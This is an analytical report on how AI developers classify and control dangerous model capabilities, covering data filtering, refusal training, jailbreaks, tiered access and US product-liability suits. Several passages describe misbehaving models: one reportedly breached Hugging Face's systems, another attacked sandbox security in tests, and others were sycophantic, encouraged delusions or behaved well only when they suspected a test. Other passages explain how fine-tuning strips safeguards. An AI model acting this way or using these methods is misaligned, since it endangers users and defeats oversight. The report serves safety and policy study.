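| Defect | Remove or repair the property before release | The team that trains the model | The property is gone, even when testers try to bring it back |
| Risk source | Keep the ability, add safeguards and monitor use | The teams that run the product | Harmful events stay rare |
| Misuse risk | Limit who can use the ability, and for what | The teams that approve customers and investigate abuse | Attackers fail to get access, or staff catch them early |
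| Propensity | Change the training | The team that trains the model | The model behaves well in real use as well as in tests |

The clearest defects in the earlier test cases were propensities, such as lying without instructions, and repairing a propensity means retraining the model. Classifying something as a defect requires a different kind of repair only when it is an ability. The company must then make the model unable to do something, which is harder to achieve and verify than changing how it behaves.

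OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to the table, because it matches safeguards to how the harm would happen. One ability can need safeguards against both malicious users and a misaligned model. The framework lists refusals, monitoring and identity checks as safeguards against malicious users. Its safeguards against a misaligned model are training in values and instruction-following, oversight of the model's actions, and restricted permissions.

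### Lowering the risk or lowering the ability

OpenAI's framework states that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". Microsoft re-rates a model's capabilities after mitigation and requires the new ratings to be low or medium. Taken literally, only Microsoft's procedure requires a less capable model.

The difference is smaller in practice. The safety mitigations Microsoft lists are refusals, customer guidance, monitoring and phased release, none of which removes a capability. Its low rating for CBRN weapons also covers a model that "does not respond to queries" about such attacks. A model that can produce detailed information about nerve agents but reliably refuses to do so can therefore get the same rating as one that can't produce any.

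In 2025, OpenAI stopped re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model and called that approach "flawed". A hypothetical example shows the likely reason. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 dangerous questions correctly before its developer trains it to refuse. After training, it refuses 95% of plain requests but only 40% of those that use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past safeguards. Repeating the test with plain requests gives a score of 4, but an attacker with a jailbreak gets 48 correct answers, and one who can remove the refusals gets all 80.

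If a register recorded only the 4, readers would think the ability had almost gone. OpenAI measures the ability on a version of the model that rarely refuses. It then tests each safeguard separately, for example by offering rewards for jailbreaks or timing how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak. If the register used this method, the row would show an ability of 80 and a separate result for each safeguard.

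Microsoft's testers can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) to bring out its full ability. But the framework doesn't specify whether they do this again after mitigation. If they do, refusals will rarely lower the rating. Otherwise, the new rating mostly measures refusals.

Autonomy, which depends heavily on planning, is a harder case for Microsoft. A model rated medium can do software tasks that take a person a few hours, while one rated high can do several days' work and correct its own mistakes. Microsoft can't train a model to refuse long tasks without making the product much less useful. It would have to lower the rating through factors outside the model, which its framework lets assessors consider, or hold the model back.

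OpenAI's framework accepts a model's lack of autonomy as one argument that the model won't cause severe harm if it is misaligned. The framework lists a test for autonomy but no safeguard that would prevent or remove it, so OpenAI evidently does not expect to take autonomy away from a model that has it.

Microsoft's approach does have the advantage of a fixed pass mark. OpenAI asks its staff to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but its framework gives no figures. A company that copies OpenAI's method should record its own figure in its register before testing the safeguard.

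### Removing knowledge before a model learns it

The best evidence that a developer can remove something dangerous from a model comes from research on biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

A keyword search flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. These documents made up about 8% of the text for the main phase of training. The strictest filter removed all of them. A milder version used a small model trained to recognise dangerous biology to check the flagged documents for the final phase, which roughly halved the number removed from that phase. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

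The researchers then tested the models on questions about weapons-related biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when each answer was scored separately, so that a model could not compare the options. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

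Methods that act on a finished model have been much less durable. Unlearning, for example, tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo existing techniques for making models resist tampering. They tested one such technique, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. It did about as well as filtering on ordinary tests, but fine-tuning quickly disabled it, even when the training text came from Wikipedia and was unrelated to weapons. A clinic that fine-tuned a model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

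A likely explanation is that later training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work that calls such a change a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. They also trained models on false biology, but this failed to suppress the knowledge and often improved the filtered models' scores.

Filtering has limits too. The filtered models could still use an answer if the researchers supplied a passage containing it. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together. But nothing the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

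The ten-thousand-step attack was also modest, taking about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing time, since the dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were small, and the questions tested harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so the results may not apply to a leading model that can work out missing facts.

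### Why Kimi kept most of its hacking skill

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried something similar in October 2026 on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run or retrain it. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two other models' scores on the same in-house test of exploiting software flaws.

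| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| A similar version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still gained about 48 points over its predecessor, though it would have gained about 57 without the cuts.

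Timing may explain part of this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with additional training, so it presumably inherited what K3 had learned about hacking. K3 had learned a fair amount. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3 well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. K3 also helped the testers develop attacks without refusing. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training text before their models had learned anything.

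Another explanation is that hacking depends only partly on specialist knowledge. A programmer who reads code closely and can see how it might fail will find security flaws without having studied attacks. K3.1 Pro is very good at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Moonshot's comparison can't show which explanation matters more.

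Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to remove the ability completely. By its own figures, the version without the cuts would have beaten DeepSeek's model, and the released one does not. This is the marginal reasoning that Ziosi and colleagues warn about, because the same aim would permit a stronger model as soon as a rival released one. Still, Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls it unusual for a model launch to include such a frank account of measuring and reducing an ability. A register needs scores from before and after a control is applied, and few developers publish both.

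### Facts and general skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. Filtering seems to work less well on propensities. In earlier studies, removing toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues offer this distinction as a hypothesis and did not test it on planning or self-modelling.

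The same reasoning suggests that planning would be very hard to filter out. Recipes, repair manuals, computer programs and histories of wars all contain plans, so a developer couldn't remove planning by dropping a small share of the training text. Developers also teach planning directly. Moonshot used reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, and that training is much of what makes the model useful as an agent. A developer that tried to remove planning would also struggle to confirm that it had succeeded, because it can't test a model's planning one fact at a time.

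Self-modelling is difficult to control for a different reason. If a developer filtered out articles about how companies test AI, the model might recognise tests less often. But a test contains its own clues, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to cheat, and a model that reasons well could use them, much as the biology models trained on filtered data used the passages that researchers gave them. A company that removed every description of AI systems would also have to put some back, since its assistant has to explain what it is.

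Much the same is true of persuasion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the instruction that made models most persuasive was to supply facts and evidence, and a developer can't filter those out of an AI health coach's answers.

OpenAI's framework lists unlearning and data filtering only as ways to erase "specific risk-enabling knowledge". A register could therefore reasonably list detailed knowledge of nerve agents as something to remove. For hacking, it would help to separate knowledge of particular attack methods, which a developer might filter out, from the general skill of finding flaws in code, which any good programming model will still have.

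### Keeping the ability and limiting access

OpenAI instead kept the ability in Astra. On August 7, when it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI moved work on the model into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and added monitoring. The framework in force since 2025 required OpenAI to halt development at the critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, and the framework contained none for that level. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and continued the rest.

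The plan that OpenAI published on September 1 used every control in the table except removal:

- **Access:** A small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber functions first, followed by defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
- **Monitoring:** Automated systems would check the model's reasoning and actions, and stop those that seemed unauthorised.
- **Training:** OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and to respect limits on what it may do.

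Training changed Astra's behaviour without weakening its skills. On cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It still got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, and in a newer test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. If an attacker tried ten jailbreaks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 59%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate, it would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. It also uses classifiers to catch harmful requests and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

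OpenAI also tested a propensity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI built tests based on the incident. Each test gave a model a very hard hacking task and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is strong evidence that Astra would not repeat that kind of breach, but weaker evidence about other situations, and Astra may have recognised some of the tests.

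Anthropic sells "the same underlying model" as two products, Fable and Mythos (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations can apply through verification programmes to use Mythos for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the arrangement began in June with an earlier pair of models. When someone asked Fable 5 about certain risky topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests.

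Most of the sessions the safeguards caught may well have been harmless. Suppose the safeguards step in during 4,000 of 100,000 sessions, and 100 of the 100,000 are dangerous. Even if the safeguards catch all 100, the other 3,900 interventions affect people who meant no harm. Those people still get an answer from a slightly less capable model, which is less of a burden than getting no answer.

It is hard to call an ability a defect when verified customers apply to use it. The same hacking skill that is a danger in Fable is the main reason customers want Mythos. Misuse is the better heading because the danger depends on who has access. Whether a tiered product also counts as a reasonable alternative design is a question for product law.

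A developer can also combine removal with tiered access. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model could filter out dangerous knowledge, then connect the model to a database of that knowledge for trusted users. This makes use of what is otherwise a weakness of filtering, that the model can still use information supplied to it. For instance, an AI health coach could have no detailed knowledge of lethal doses, while poison-control staff used a version that could look them up.

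Tiers help less when the harm doesn't come mainly from who is using the product. Suppose 30,000 of the health coach's 100,000 users come through clinics that the company has checked. The company keeps the coach fully persuasive for them and reduces its persuasiveness to the human rate for everyone else. Clinic staff catch half of the harmful cases among their own patients. That leaves 37 serious illnesses a year and 460 people who quit smoking, which is better than the 40 and 400 from retraining the coach for everyone. But the block on medicine advice did better still, with 15 illnesses, and kept all 600 successes, because most of the harm came from wrong advice rather than dishonest customers.

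### When the controls fail

Removing a capability can also remove its defensive uses. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations check their own software, including older systems that get little attention. If its test scores carried over to defensive work, an organisation with 200 flaws in its software would find 19 fewer of them with the filtered model. Mistakes in the filter are also slow to correct, because a developer that finds one after training may have to retrain the model.

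A company may close a row in the register before the capability is fully removed. For example, it might ask the model plain questions, get no dangerous answers and stop monitoring. If a reseller then fine-tunes the model or uploads a few scientific papers, the ability can return with no one watching for it. The closing condition should therefore require testers to try fine-tuning and uploading papers, both separately and together. Based on the evidence from O'Brien and colleagues, current models would probably fail the combined test, so the row should stay open.

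Failures of safeguards and monitoring are easier to notice, because the risk's entry in the register stays open and someone keeps checking the results. These controls also burden some honest users. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, long-running tasks and some work that does not appear directly related to security. ChatGPT users may be able to approve a paused action and continue, but developers using OpenAI's API can't, so their task stops.

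Access limits can fail by admitting the wrong organisation, which then gets the full capability. They can also shut out a small hospital that needs to secure its network but can't pass the verification process. Attackers can avoid that process by downloading an open model that solved at least 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks.

Changing a model's propensity to do something leaves its ability to do it intact, so a failure can be as serious as if the company had done nothing. The failure may also go unnoticed if the model behaves well only when it suspects a test. OpenAI seems to recognize this risk, since it monitors Astra in use even though the model did well in tests.

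All of these controls except removal depend largely on the developer continuing to run the model. As AsiaOne notes, once people have downloaded open weights, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Refusal training comes with the weights, but anyone with modest equipment can undo it with further training.

Suppose the health-coach company publishes its model's weights, and resellers serving half its users run their own copies without the block on medicine advice. Serious illnesses would rise from 15 a year to about 38, and the company could not restore the block on those copies. The register for an open-weight model should therefore score each risk as if the removable safeguards were absent.

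This makes filtering more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones, because it is the only one of these controls with good evidence that it survives a lot of retraining. But filtering works best on specialised knowledge. For a broad skill such as planning, the developer's main remaining control is deciding whether to publish the weights, and the developer can't reverse that decision once people have copies.

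## Liability in the United States

If a user of the AI health coach stops taking a heart medicine on its advice and falls seriously ill, the company may have to defend its choice of controls in court. Showing that the coach was persuasive would not be enough for the user to win. In most states, a maker is liable for three kinds of defect even if it was not careless. Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026) lists these as manufacturing defects, design defects, and missing or ineffective warnings. An injured person can also sue for negligence, which requires proof of carelessness.

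Most US liability law comes from state courts. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarises it in books called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to.

### Three kinds of defect

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court described a product with a manufacturing defect as one that differs from "the manufacturer's intended result" or from other units of the same line. An emergent capability rarely fits this description, because every copy of a model has the same parameters and so the same ability. But if a company has written down a limit on a capability, a user could argue that every copy departs from the intended result by exceeding it. The health-coach company could face this argument if its design documents capped persuasion at the human rate.

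A design defect is a flaw in the plan that all the units share. Courts use two tests for it, and California uses both.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, make this argument against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test suits claims about how a chatbot behaves, since most people would expect a chatbot not to encourage a teenager's suicide.

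The consumer expectations test is less suited to claims about an AI system's abilities. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Few people know how often an AI health coach should change users' minds, but they do expect it not to talk them out of taking a medicine they need.

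The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the injured person usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible one that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Leaving out that alternative must also have made the product not reasonably safe. In California, by contrast, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

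In the health coach example, a good lawyer would propose the block on medicine advice, rather than retraining, as the alternative design. On the invented figures, the block prevents more illnesses and just as many people give up smoking. If the lawyer won, the defect would be the missing block, and the company could keep selling an equally persuasive coach.

The same test helps explain why a lawsuit over specialised knowledge would be easier to win than one over planning. Someone injured by a weapon that a chatbot helped make could point to the cheap data filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Nobody has a comparable way to remove planning. Courts are also reluctant to accept an alternative that amounts to a different product, and an agent that can't plan would arguably be one.

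A product sold in tiers falls somewhere in between. Anthropic's Fable is good evidence that a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards is feasible. But customers who want Mythos for security research need the capabilities those safeguards block, so Fable may not be a reasonable alternative for them. If Anthropic gave Mythos to the wrong organisation, a victim might do better to argue that the company vetted its customers carelessly.

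A product has a warning defect when it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This depends mostly on what the maker knew or should have known. The health-coach company would have difficulty claiming ignorance, because its own test showed that the coach is more persuasive than human advisers. It might warn users that the coach can sound convincing when it is wrong.

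Such a warning may do little good, though, since forewarning people made no detectable difference in Costello and colleagues' experiments. Warning someone other than the user might work better. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that she would have kept her son off a chatbot app if she had known its dangers, and the judge accepted this as the basis for a claim.

### Good whiskey and the rabies vaccine

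American law has long dealt with products whose danger is inseparable from their use. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) makes sellers liable for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. Two of the section's official comments are closely relevant to general AI abilities.

Under comment i, good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a toxic by-product, is. By analogy, a health coach would not be unreasonably dangerous merely because it is persuasive, but it would be if it invented side effects to win an argument. The law would then treat persuasion much as a register does when it classifies the ability as a risk source and the lying as a defect.

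The analogy depends on what buyers know. Under comment i, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer with common knowledge would expect. Everyone knows that whiskey makes people drunk, but many users probably don't know that a chatbot can out-argue a champion debater. A company that relied on this comment would have to show that its customers understood the danger, which gives it a reason to publish its test results.

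What society accepts can also change. The same comment treats good tobacco like good whiskey. In 1987, California passed a law that protected makers of common consumer products known to be unsafe, including sugar, alcohol, butter and tobacco. The legislature removed tobacco from the law ten years later.

Comment k covers products that are "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could do serious harm but prevented a dreadful death. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. Courts have applied the comment mostly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices, so an AI company could not rely on it.

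The health-coach company would have trouble using the comment anyway. Retraining may be unable to make persuasion safe, but the company can make the coach much safer by blocking advice on medicines. A developer would have a stronger case if it had tried the known safeguards and could show that the remaining danger was inseparable from the benefit. That defence could also expire, because the comment refers to the present state of human knowledge, and a tradeoff that was unavoidable in 2025 may be avoidable by 2028.

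### What the plaintiffs blame

In the best-known cases, the plaintiffs mostly avoid these comments by attacking features that a company could change without making its model less capable.

*Garcia* began after Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a fictional character. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let the product liability claims go ahead. The parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, and no jury decided whether the app was defective. Rinkerman describes the settlement's terms as largely undisclosed.

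The largest group of cases is in California. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported coordination. Adam Raine's father and a bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was murdered, opposed it.

The petition for coordination claims that ChatGPT fostered psychological dependency through its persistent memory of personal details, human-like mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", insistence on long conversations and round-the-clock availability. It also alleges poor safety testing, weak guardrails and a failure to warn. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that four of the cases also allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding a suicide.

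Sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them, is a propensity, while memory and constant availability are closer to affordances. OpenAI could change any of them and still sell a model that reasons, plans and persuades as well as before. Persuasion appears in these cases mainly as the means of harm.

The murder-suicide case involves the same kind of complaint. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed Adams, his 83-year-old mother, and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Emily Lyons, the administrator of his estate, claims that the chatbot confirmed his delusion that his mother was trying to kill him. Adams's estate is suing separately in state court, and Fortune (2025) reported that the estate wants an order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards.

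OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons case because it overlapped with a state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026). According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the judge had substantial doubt that the state case would resolve the federal one. The ruling was about where the claims could proceed and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

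Some cases about violence also involve planning, but the complaints are again mostly about missing safeguards. The complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman choose weapons and a time when the campus would be busy. It blames OpenAI for a product that kept taking part in such conversations and did not alert a human. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another lawsuit, over a "personalized plan" for a woman to kill her husband, as a complaint about inadequate safeguards.

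A consumer-protection claim in *Garcia* comes closest among these cases to addressing self-modelling. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) reports that the judge allowed the claim, which was based on chatbots that presented themselves as real people or licensed professionals. In that respect, the plaintiff wanted a chatbot that was more accurate about what it is.

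State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight lawsuits they filed on October 14, which mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which comes closer to challenging what the systems can do.

One recent lawsuit does challenge rising capability itself. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the risks will rise as long as the companies "continue to increase the capabilities" of systems they can't control. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports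 that the groups want the companies to halt further development. Because the groups are asking for an order rather than compensation for an injury, they may not need to identify a safer design. But a judge may hesitate to grant a request so much broader than adding a safeguard to one chatbot.

| Case | What the plaintiffs mainly blame | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | A chatbot that seems human, and missing warnings | Settled in January 2026 |
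| California cases, including *Raine* | Sycophancy, memory, human-like manner, weak safeguards | Coordinated in San Francisco and still in dispute |
| *Lyons* | Encouragement of delusions, rushed safety testing | Proceeding alongside the state case |
| *Joshi* | No refusal of dangerous conversations and no alert to a human | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it |
| Advocacy groups' lawsuit | Growing capability without reliable control | Filed in November 2026 |

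Bernard and Hendrix report that lawyers filed four more private lawsuits in October and expected them to join the group in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on December 1. No court appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot's design was defective.

### Products, services and speech

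The plaintiffs focus on features partly in response to three legal defences. The most basic is that a chatbot is not a product. Strict liability applies to products and generally not to services. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings.

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Rinkerman compares this with two earlier cases. A Connecticut court had held that a violent video game was not a product when the alleged harm came from its ideas, and a Florida court had held that the Lyft app was a product when the alleged harm came from how the app worked.

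California courts have disagreed about whether social media is a product. One judge dismissed a design claim, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service. A federal judge examined each feature to see whether it resembled a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. That verdict may encourage plaintiffs, but negligence claims do not depend on product status the way strict liability claims do.

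The feature-by-feature approach is hard to apply to persuasion because persuasive ability shows up only in what a chatbot writes, while a memory setting or an age check is easy to separate from the writing. A judge who followed *Garcia* closely might decide that a claim about excessive persuasion was really about the ideas the model expressed.

The second defence rests on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway let the company raise its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage. Calvert (2026) argues in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that the output is protected. If higher courts agree, most injury claims would probably fail unless the plaintiffs could meet the demanding test for incitement. A claim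 that a truthful chatbot's arguments were too persuasive would be especially vulnerable, since making good arguments is central to what the amendment protects.

The third defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from claims over content that other people provide. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls this defence highly unlikely to work for AI companies. That seems right when a model composes its own reply, but less certain when it mostly repeats someone else's web page. Bloomberg Government points out that the ruling in *Garcia* did not address Section 230.

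Plaintiffs also have to prove causation, which is hard in suicide cases because many things can contribute to a death. In *Raine*, OpenAI cites the boy's existing problems in its answer and says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted. In *Joshi*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

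Nobody programs a model's replies line by line, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative system makes the choices it does (quoted in National Law Review). Defendants could therefore argue that the usual analysis of alternative designs doesn't fit. But an engineer can show that a block on certain replies works without explaining every parameter behind it. Not knowing why a model behaves as it does is a bigger obstacle when the proposed alternative is a different way of training it, because the plaintiff then has to predict how the retrained model would have behaved.

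### Unplanned abilities in the AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. Its definition of "design" explicitly covers emergent abilities. The definition includes a system's "intended or known material characteristics" and the usual result of the development process, "including unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". The selection of training data, testing and fine-tuning also count as design.

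The core of the definition would exclude an ability that the developer neither intended nor knew about. The addition includes such abilities, and a court would probably apply the more specific wording. A company could then no longer argue that an ability isn't part of its design because nobody planned it.

The words "usual result" leave some room for argument. Zhao and colleagues found that chance can decide whether a small model acquires a skill. If a skill appeared in only one training run out of twenty, the developer might argue that it was not a usual result. The victim could reply that an unexpected skill is by definition unusual, and that the developer chose to sell the model that had it.

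Counting an ability as part of the design does not make it a defect. To win a design claim based on carelessness, the injured person would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk. The health coach's persuasiveness would be part of its design, but the user would still need to point to an alternative design, such as one with the block on medicine advice.

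The bill is less clear about strict liability, which makes a developer liable for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" even if it took all possible care. The rule on alternative designs refers to claims based on carelessness, so a plaintiff might argue that it doesn't apply to strict liability. Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, criticises the bill for putting strict liability into a single category and leaving open what counts as a defect in software. The category would also have to cover manufacturing defects, because the bill has no separate claim for them. If a court read the category broadly, it could treat a dangerous ability as a defect without proof that anyone could have built a safer model.

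The bill's list of harms includes a "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". This could cover manipulation that causes no illness or financial loss. Honest persuasion also changes behaviour, but most reasonable people would not be offended by a coach that got a smoker to quit. Courts would therefore have to decide which changes are distortions.

Resellers could also be liable if they substantially modified the product or deliberately misused it. That covers the dishonest reseller who makes the health coach argue against medicines. But the developer would remain liable for a defective product that someone misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, so classifying persuasion as misuse would not shift all the liability to the reseller. The bill would also ban contract terms with resellers that unreasonably limit liability for harm the product causes.

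The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary describes the bill as holding companies "accountable for their choices". A company chooses a model's training data, tests and release, though it does not choose an unexpected skill in the ordinary sense. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee, and Lanphear thinks it unlikely to pass as written.

### A company's own register as evidence

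In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. National Law Review expects the plaintiffs in San Francisco to ask for safety evaluations, records of attempts to break the model's safeguards, and any documentation of known risks. That last category would include a risk register. Discovery can be extensive. Anderson Kill's *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports that a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chat logs.

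A register is most useful to a plaintiff as proof of notice, meaning that the company knew of a danger. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff alleged that Google's internal reports had revealed defects in the language model behind Character.AI. Judge Conway held that such allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Rinkerman adds that courts have awarded punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, against companies that knew of a danger and failed to warn.

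A company can have notice of one risk without having notice of another. Judge Seeborg wrote in *Lyons* that failure to warn depends on the company's knowledge, "actual or constructive", meaning what it knew or should have known. He also wrote that OpenAI's knowledge of the risk to Soelberg himself may differ from its knowledge of the risk to his mother. A risk register row that reads "may reinforce delusions and lead users to harm themselves" would therefore be strong evidence in the case about Soelberg's suicide and weaker evidence in the case about his mother's murder.

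The content of a risk register entry matters more than its heading, but the heading could still affect a case. The table, inferred from the general rules on notice and foreseeability, shows how each side might use an entry.

| Entry in the register | How an injured user might use it | How the company might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The company itself thought the product was faulty | It found the fault and repaired it before the sale |
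| Risk source | The company knew that the ability could hurt people | It studied the danger and added a safeguard |
| Misuse risk | The company foresaw the misuse | Someone else did the harm despite its precautions |
| Accepted residual risk | The company expected injuries and sold the product anyway | It compared the danger with the benefits |

An engineer who writes "defect" in a risk register may mean only that a test result missed its target. A jury could read the word as an admission, although the legal question is whether the product meets the law's tests for a defect. The company's lawyers will therefore probably prefer "risk source". Changing the label would not hide what the company knew, and an entry that someone closed too early might look worse than either label.

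Accepted risks are the most legally sensitive entries. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. The evidence included crash tests that had shown the fuel system's weakness and estimates of how cheaply Ford could have improved it. The health-coach company's register would record 15 expected illnesses a year even with the block in place. To defend that entry, the company would need to show that it had looked for further safeguards and explain why it had rejected them.

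A register can also help the company. Bloomberg Government's article calls recorded test results a "crucial defense", and National Law Review predicts that companies with thorough, documented testing will be in a much better position than those without it. Under California's version of the risk-utility test, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, which will be hard without records of either.

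### Repairs after an injury

Companies may worry that adding a safeguard after an accident amounts to admitting that the old product was defective. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The person can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the measure was feasible if the company denies it.

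Suppose the health-coach company adds its block on medicine advice in June. A user who fell ill in March and sues in federal court cannot offer the block as proof that the earlier coach was defective, but can offer it as a rebuttal if the company argues that nobody could have built such a block. The rule would not exclude the block in a suit by a user who fell ill in July through a reseller's copy without it, because the company had already built it by then.

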